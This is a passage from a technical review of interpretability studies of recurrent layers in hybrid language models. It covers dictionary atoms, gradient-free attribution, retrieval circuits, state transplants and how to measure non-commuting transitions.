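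The test also leaves the erasure in place, because it removes β_t v_t k_tᵀ rather than the corrected write u_t k_tᵀ. Its deletion control therefore corresponds to the original-value attribution. In the example with keys 60 degrees apart, removing the second write's β_t v_t k_tᵀ would reduce the reading to 0, while removing its corrected write would reduce it only to 0.5. When the memory already holds something close to the new value, Young's deletion control does more damage than skipping the update would, so an atom can outperform the control more easily.

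The atoms' similarity to real writes doesn't explain their success. Young divided the 316 atoms into 222 that resemble individual writes, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, and 94 that do not. The first group beat deletion 91.4% of the time and the second 89.0%, a difference that chance could explain. Similarity mattered when Young enlarged an atom to the size of the original write. One atom from the second group then disturbed the predictions 13 times as much as deletion did, while atoms from the first group still beat deletion.

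Training with rank-one atoms wasn't necessary either. Young trained an autoencoder on the same states with no restriction on its atoms, and kept only the strongest rank-one part of each reconstruction. This method won 91.36% of comparisons in layer 9, against 91.25% for WriteSAE.

Some atoms are active in recognizable places, such as delimiters next to list numbers or fragments of newly introduced names. Removing one atom's contribution at 150 positions lowered the log-probability of the token it promoted most by a median of 0.116. But that token's median rank was about 68,000 before the edit, so the model was already unlikely to produce it.

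### Predicting the effect of an edit from the gates

Young also derived a formula for how a small edit to the state changes a later logit, the score from which the model calculates a token's probability. Suppose we add εp rᵀ to the state at token s. As with a deleted coordinate, only the later transitions act on this change within the layer, so at token t it is exactly

εp rᵀA_{s+1} … A_t.

Young's formula keeps the gates in these transitions and drops the non-commuting matrices I − β_j k_j k_jᵀ, which leaves εGp rᵀ, where G is the product of the gates. If e is the token's output embedding, the predicted change in its logit is

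εG(rᵀq_t)(pᵀe).

The accuracy of the approximation depends on the overlap between r and the later keys. Each dropped matrix would change r to r − β_j(rᵀk_j)k_j, which is almost r if r and k_j are nearly orthogonal. The formula is exact for this part of the calculation if r is orthogonal to every later key.

Small overlaps between later keys and r can still add up. Suppose later keys point in independent random directions in 128 dimensions, with β = 1 and no decay. A query at r would then recover on average 92% of the edit after 10 tokens but only 46% after 100, whereas the formula predicts 100% in both cases. The formula should therefore be most accurate over short distances, or for key directions that the following text seldom uses.

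Young reports a median R² of 0.98 between predicted and measured changes. That figure overstates how well the gates alone predict the changes. Young describes the formula in the main text as having no fitted parameters, but in the appendix estimates G from the measured changes by least squares. The fitted G also absorbs the effect of all the later layers, and it follows the product of the gates only approximately. The fit is good only for the tokens whose logits change most, and R² falls to about 0.05 for the token ranked 50th.

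In a separate test, Young used the formula to choose edits that should raise the logits of particular tokens. The formula predicted the direction of the change fairly well but its size poorly. The change had the predicted sign in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the correlation between predicted and measured size was only 0.16, and R² was slightly negative.

The direction can be enough to steer a model. Young wrote the chosen direction into the state at three consecutive positions, at three times the normal size. When the model had initially ranked the target token between 100th and 1,000th, the target appeared in all 300 continuations of 20 tokens, compared with a third without the edit. Doubling the strength made the edit less effective, and targets that didn't suit the context never appeared. The experiment used only eight target tokens.

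### Where the dictionary fails

Replacement works in some models and not in others.

| Model | Positions tested | Atom beats deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B (Gated DeltaNet) | 4,851 | 92.4% |
| Mamba-2, 370M | 2,500 | 88.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (Gated DeltaNet) | 600 | 48% |
| DeltaNet, 1.3B | 395 | 48.3% |
| RWKV-7, 1.5B | 6,591 | 45.3% |

An atom that did no better than deletion would beat it about half the time, so the last three results are at or below chance. The failure on Qwen3.5-4B is the most worrying, because that model has the same type of recurrent layer as the smaller one and its dictionary reconstructed the state more accurately. Young concludes that reconstructing a state and imitating a write are different goals, and proposes training the dictionary on an objective that rewards imitating writes. The decomposition into corrected writes would supply suitable training examples.

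The DeltaNet result supports this diagnosis. A few dictionary atoms matched the model's writes almost perfectly, with a median cosine similarity of 0.997, but replacement still failed. Young attributes this to DeltaNet's lack of a decay gate. Without one, old writes accumulate until one direction accounts for about 98% of the state's variance, so a dictionary trained on states learns the average write instead of the one made at a particular token.

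Young explains differences between architectures partly by the form of their writes, and classifies Mamba-2's write as diagonal. But Mamba-2's transition is diagonal, while its write, Δ_t x_t B_tᵀ, is rank one, like Gated DeltaNet's. Comparing the two architectures therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the write's form.

The logit formula also failed on Mamba-2, where its R² was −0.07, compared with −0.05 on Qwen3.5-4B. Using the formula to steer Mamba-2's output had no effect in 3,600 trials. Mamba-2's transitions are single numbers, which always commute, and the product of its gates describes exactly how an edit fades, so non-commuting transitions cannot be the cause. The error must come from another part of the formula, such as its treatment of the later layers or the form of the atoms.

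Even where replacement works, the atoms aren't stable across training runs. When Young retrained the dictionary from different random starting points, the number of atoms in each of the two groups varied by only 4–12%, but fewer than 1% of individual atoms recurred with a cosine similarity above 0.9. An atom labeled in one run of the autoencoder would therefore probably not appear in another run on the same states.

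### Following a response back through the whole recurrence

WriteSAE's formula simplifies the path from a write to the output. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) follows the whole path, including every transition. It aims to identify which words in a prompt made a given response more or less likely. The method runs the model twice on the same response, once with the original prompt and once with the chosen words replaced by an end-of-text token. It then divides the change in the response's log-probability among those words.

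For each operation in the network, DeltaTrace finds a set of slopes that exactly relates the change in inputs to the change in output when words are replaced. For a function of one number, the slope is the change in output divided by the change in input. Ordinary gradients can't do this exactly, because they describe very small changes and replacing words makes large ones. The method combines the slopes backwards from the response to the words. The resulting credits can be positive or negative, and they add up to the measured change.

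When both inputs to a multiplication change, DeltaTrace has to divide the change in the product between them. Suppose *a* rises from 1 to 3 and *b* from 2 to 5, so their product rises from 2 to 15. If *a* changes first, it accounts for 4 of the increase of 13 and *b* accounts for 9. If *b* changes first, *a* accounts for 10 and *b* for 3. DeltaTrace averages the two orders, assigning 7 to *a* and 6 to *b*.

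In a Gated DeltaNet layer, the state, gates, keys, values and queries can all differ at once between two runs. Liang and colleagues split each update into the decay, the read at the current key, the corrected write and the final read by the query. They trace the differences through the whole sequence twice, swapping the roles of the two runs the second time, and average the results. Averaging is a convention, since the results of either calculation alone would also add up to the correct total.

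If replacing the words changed only their values and not the keys or gates, the recurrence would be linear in those values. DeltaTrace would then agree with the original-value attribution and assign credits of 0 and 1 in the first example of the table. In a real model, the keys and gates change too, and DeltaTrace also credits a word for its effect on what the layer erases and retains.

Liang and colleagues compared the method with FlashTrace, an earlier attribution method, on 1,243 examples from 13 tasks. They ran both methods on the transformer Qwen3-8B and the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B. One test measures how much of the annotated evidence appears among the highest-ranked words. The other removes words in order of their credit, highest first, and averages the response's remaining score, so a lower average means that the important words were ranked nearer the top. The table gives some of the results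 for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Task | Evidence found, FlashTrace | Evidence found, DeltaTrace | Deletion score, FlashTrace | Deletion score, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| retrieve the values of 2 keys | 52.9% | 71.9% | 0.098 | 0.100 |
| retrieve the values of 8 keys | 10.7% | 14.6% | 0.370 | 0.403 |
| retrieve 2 values of one key | 60.5% | 83.5% | 0.097 | 0.080 |
| follow a variable through 10 assignments | 81.9% | 94.2% | 0.154 | 0.156 |
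| HotpotQA, questions that combine several facts | 58.3% | 95.8% | 0.215 | 0.147 |
| MATH, mathematical problems | – | – | 0.378 | 0.264 |

For HotpotQA, the evidence columns show the share of questions for which the method found every supporting fact. DeltaTrace found more evidence than FlashTrace on all 11 tasks with annotations and had a better deletion score on 9 of 13. On Qwen3-8B, it had the best deletion score of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. On 16 examples with that model, it took about as long as FlashTrace (11.4 seconds against 12.2) and used less memory.

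The evidence test is more independent than the deletion test, which may favour DeltaTrace because it replaces words with the same end-of-text token that DeltaTrace uses to define its credits. Neither test isolates the recurrent layers, because Qwen3.5-9B's attention layers may do much of the retrieval. Running the same tests on a model with only Gated DeltaNet layers would avoid this problem.

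## Evidence from trained language models

Non-commuting transitions rule out a fixed eigenbasis, but many experiments on trained models don't need one. A researcher can switch off a whole layer, or copy its whole state from a run on one text into a run on another, without choosing coordinates.

### A retrieval circuit in Qwen3.5

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, used experiments of this kind to find out what recurrent layers contribute when a hybrid model looks something up. Each prompt contained a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and a question about one key. The researchers also supplied the start of the response, so the next token had to be the answer.

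Their main model was Qwen3.5-9B, which has eight blocks of three Gated DeltaNet layers, with an attention layer after each block. To locate the lookup, they cut the model off after each layer in turn. Accuracy stayed at chance until they included the attention layer after the fifth block, when it rose two thirds of the way from chance to the full model's score. They call this layer the reader.

They then tested each recurrent block in two ways. Removal sets the block's recurrent output to zero at every token. A transplant replaces its output at the last token with the output from another prompt, which has the same dictionary but asks about a different key. Two blocks stood out:

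- **Encode**, the first block. Removing it cut accuracy from 1.00 to 0.01, but transplanting its output changed nothing. A linear map applied to each token separately could replace the block without any loss of accuracy on this task, so its part in retrieval needs no memory of earlier tokens.
- **Address**, the block just before the reader. Transplanting its output made the model answer the other prompt's question in 99% of pairs, which no other block did. Removing it left accuracy at 1.00, because later attention layers recovered the answer, but the reader's attention to the correct entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06.

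The recurrent state of the Address block records which key the question is about, and attention uses this to find the value. Zeng and colleagues copied the states of the block's three layers from one prompt to another just before the last token, then let the model process that token normally. The answer switched in 99% of cases. Copying the states of the first or fourth block had no effect, and neither did giving the Address block the other prompt's input at the last token without changing its state.

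Copying a state works even though Gated DeltaNet's transitions don't commute, because both prompts run through the same weights and a query reads a copied state exactly as it would read the original. But the experiment is an easy test of memory, since the supplied start of the response names the key a few tokens before the end and the state has to carry it through only a few transitions. The experiment also doesn't show which directions of the state hold the key.

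The circuit is harder to isolate in larger models, for reasons unrelated to eigenvectors. In Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, no single block could redirect the answer, but transplanting several blocks together did so in 98% and 75% of cases, respectively.

### The circuit transfers between Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2

Zeng and colleagues found the same two roles in IBM's Granite 4.0 hybrids, whose recurrent layers are Mamba-2. Mamba-2's transitions always commute, while Gated DeltaNet's generally don't. This comparison could therefore have revealed a difference in how the models organize retrieval if non-commuting transitions caused one.

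The researchers also moved Address blocks between the two families. They fitted linear maps to translate between the models' internal representations and left the models' own weights unchanged. The table gives the receiving model's accuracy after they replaced its Address block. With recurrence off, the new block keeps its feedforward layers, but its recurrent output is zero.

| Source of the new block | Receiving model | Block removed | New block, recurrence off | New block, complete |
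|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Granite 4.0 1B | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Granite 4.0 1B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.0 7B | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Granite 4.0 7B | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

The first three transfers depend on the recurrent computation, because the same blocks do poorly without it. The fourth mostly failed. Granite 4.0 7B divides the work between two Address blocks with an attention layer between them, and the transfer left out that layer. The researchers also measured Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy right after the reader, where even the intact model scores only 0.75.

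These results show that the two kinds of layer can do the same job, and that the same experiments can detect that job in both. The layers may still store the target in different ways, because the fitted maps connect the inputs and outputs of the blocks, and the researchers never copied a state from one architecture into the other.

### What the state carries over from a context

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of memory more directly in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. They had a model read a context, kept either the attention layers' stored keys and values or the recurrent state, and then asked a question. Some contexts contained a dictionary, and others contained an instruction to answer only in a certain language. The table gives accuracy with each memory alone.

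| Model | Recurrent layer | Lookup, state only | Lookup, attention only | Language, state only | Language, attention only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Gated DeltaNet | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Kimi Linear 48B | Kimi Delta Attention | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | Mamba | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | Mamba | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

Lookups depended on attention, while the language of the answer depended mostly on the recurrent state. This fits the Encode–Address circuit. The model processes the question normally in every condition, so it can compute which key to look up even without the recurrent state from the context.

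Deleting one memory puts a model in a condition absent from its training, which could cause failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the attention memory of one context with the recurrent state of another. In Qwen3.5-4B, every answer took its value from the first context and its language from the second. The same was true of 98–100% of answers from Kimi Linear and 99% from Falcon-H1-3B, but only about 72% from Falcon-H1-34B.

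The recurrent state also preserves the gist of a list better than its exact words. After a list such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream", Qwen3.5-4B, using only its recurrent state, wrongly accepted a related word such as "sleep" as a list item in 87% of cases and an unrelated word in 10%. The figures for Falcon-H1-3B were 45% and 0%. The error occurs in both architectures, so non-commuting transitions cannot be its only cause.

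Anyone repeating such experiments should check that the restored state reaches the model. Afendulev and colleagues warn that most public implementations ignore it, without an error message, when the question is fed in as one chunk. In one model, restoring the state did not change the output at all until they fed in the question one token at a time.

### Overlapping keys and recall

In these hybrids, attention does the exact lookups. A purely recurrent model has to do them from its state, where items with overlapping keys interfere. Suppose a DeltaNet memory holds an item at key k, and a later token has key k′, value v′ and write strength β′. If the keys overlap by c = k·k′, the token changes what a query at k returns by

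β′c(v′ − Sk′).

*Systolic Linear Attention* (2026) derives this for β′ = 1 and notes that the total error need not grow in proportion to the number of writes. In an additive memory, the same token changes the reading by cv′, a change that *Integral DeltaNet* (2026) describes as interference. Overlapping keys therefore disturb recall whether or not the transitions commute.

Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, compared how well small recurrent layers, each with a memory of 1,024 numbers, recalled 32 key-value pairs. They trained RWKV-7 with and without its removal term, which makes its transitions non-diagonal. The full version recalled 70% of the values, and the diagonal version recalled 38%.

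Most of this advantage disappeared once both versions had a short convolution over the last few tokens. They then scored 99.2% and 95.8%, and both came close to 100% with better learning rates. A Mamba-2 layer with its usual convolution scored 85%, more than the full RWKV-7 without one. In these small models, the convolution mattered more than the type of transition.

Every recurrent layer failed a second test, in which four pairs came before a stretch of distracting tokens. Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 and RWKV-7 all scored 1.7–1.9%, which is chance, while attention scored 100%. Boesch and Wee attribute the failures to the distractors' writes, which the layers had not learned to suppress. When the distance between the pairs and the question varied during training, 7 of 10 Gated DeltaNet runs learned the task, compared with 1 of 10 runs that had only extra questions to train on, which supports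 this explanation. Boesch and Wee didn't measure how much the keys overlapped, so the results don't show how much interference a given overlap causes. Commuting and non-commuting layers failed alike, which suggests that token order was not the cause.

### A case where single transitions mislead

Gated DeltaNet-2 shows the clearest practical effect of non-commuting transitions. In *KDA+*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Gated DeltaNet-2 models on 64,000-token sequences, and 3 of 8 pretraining runs broke down numerically. They replayed the sequence that triggered one failure, keeping the writes of the first 64 tokens and setting all later writes to zero. The states of Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention decayed, but the state of Gated DeltaNet-2 kept growing, so its transitions alone were amplifying old content.

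The cause is that Gated DeltaNet-2 reads old content along one direction and subtracts it along another. For example, with a key of (0.6, 0.8) and erase gates of almost 1 and almost 0, the transition's eigenvalues are about 0.64 and 1, yet it turns the row (0.8, −0.6) into about (0.51, −0.98), which is 11% longer. Sustained growth requires eigenvectors that change from token to token. If the transitions share an eigenbasis, as they do when this one is repeated, the eigenvalues of their product are also at most 1, so the row cannot grow without limit.

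As in RWKV-7, the state can therefore grow without any sign of it in the eigenvalues of single transitions. The training loss can also fail to show this growth. In one run that finished normally, an entry of the state had reached about 3 × 10³⁶.

### How to measure non-commutation in a checkpoint

No study appears to have reported key overlaps or commutators for a released language model. In a small one-layer DeltaNet trained on a toy task, *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) measured an average overlap of 0.219 between the keys of inputs with nothing in common. That is more than twice the typical overlap of random directions in 128 dimensions.

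Two other studies measured related quantities, but neither reports how much the order of tokens matters. Yao and colleagues recorded decay gates for every Gated DeltaNet head in a Qwen model and for all 81,920 key coordinates of a model with Kimi Delta Attention. *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) found that in the median head of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, one direction holds 85% of the state's total squared size. This direction forms whatever the prompt, even when the tokens are random. The rest of the state holds the information from the input, and a median of 6 directions account for 90% of the squared size of that part.

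The missing measurement needs only quantities that the model already computes. For Gated DeltaNet, it could go as follows:

1. Run the model on ordinary text and record each head's normalized keys, write strengths and decay gates.
2. For pairs of tokens at various distances, compute the commutator norm ββ′|c|√(1 − c²), leaving out the gates because they don't affect order.
3. Multiply the true transitions over a stretch of text and divide by the product of the gates. If the result, R, is close to the identity, the gates alone describe how the memory fades.
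4. Compare R with its transpose, Rᵀ. Without the gates, each transition is symmetric, so Rᵀ is the product of the same transitions in reverse order.

Step 4 is needed because R can differ from the identity even when all the transitions commute, for instance if every key is the same. Kimi Delta Attention and RWKV-7 need explicit matrix products in steps 2 and 4, because their transitions aren't symmetric. Even a large commutator shows only that order can affect the state. It doesn't guarantee that a model learns to use order, as *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) points out.

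For example, suppose two tokens have β = β′ = 0.5 and their keys overlap by c = 0.1. The commutator norm is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × √0.99 ≈ 0.025.

If these two tokens are neighbours, swapping them would change the old content in any row of the state by at most 2.5% of its length. A researcher could probably ignore this change in an experiment on a few tokens.

Over a long text, the small terms may add up. Reversing 100 tokens takes 4,950 swaps of neighbours, each of which can contribute a change. Many of these changes point in different directions and partly cancel, so their sum is far below the worst case. Still, for independent random keys in 128 dimensions with β = 0.5, the typical difference between R and Rᵀ grows from about 0.3% of the size of R after 2 tokens to 18% after 100, and is about as large as R after 1,000. By then, the delta rule has also reduced old content to about 5% of its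 size, a loss that one could not predict from the gates alone.

Trained keys are not random, however. The best evidence on their combined effect comes from Liu and colleagues, who recorded the keys, write strengths and gates of a small hybrid model with 96 Gated DeltaNet heads, then multiplied together the actual transition matrices between a planted fact and the question about it. Over 6,535 tokens, 18 heads had directions that kept at least 37% of their content, with an average of 58 per head. Random keys with β = 0.5 would have preserved essentially no content over the same span.

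These 18 heads must therefore have either very small write strengths or keys confined to a limited set of directions. Small write strengths would make the commutators small. Confined keys could overlap heavily and make order matter a great deal within those directions, while leaving the others almost untouched. Young's gates-only formula should work well in the untouched directions, because it requires an edit to be nearly orthogonal to later keys. Liu and colleagues report the singular values of the products but not the overlaps between keys, so their results are consistent with either case.
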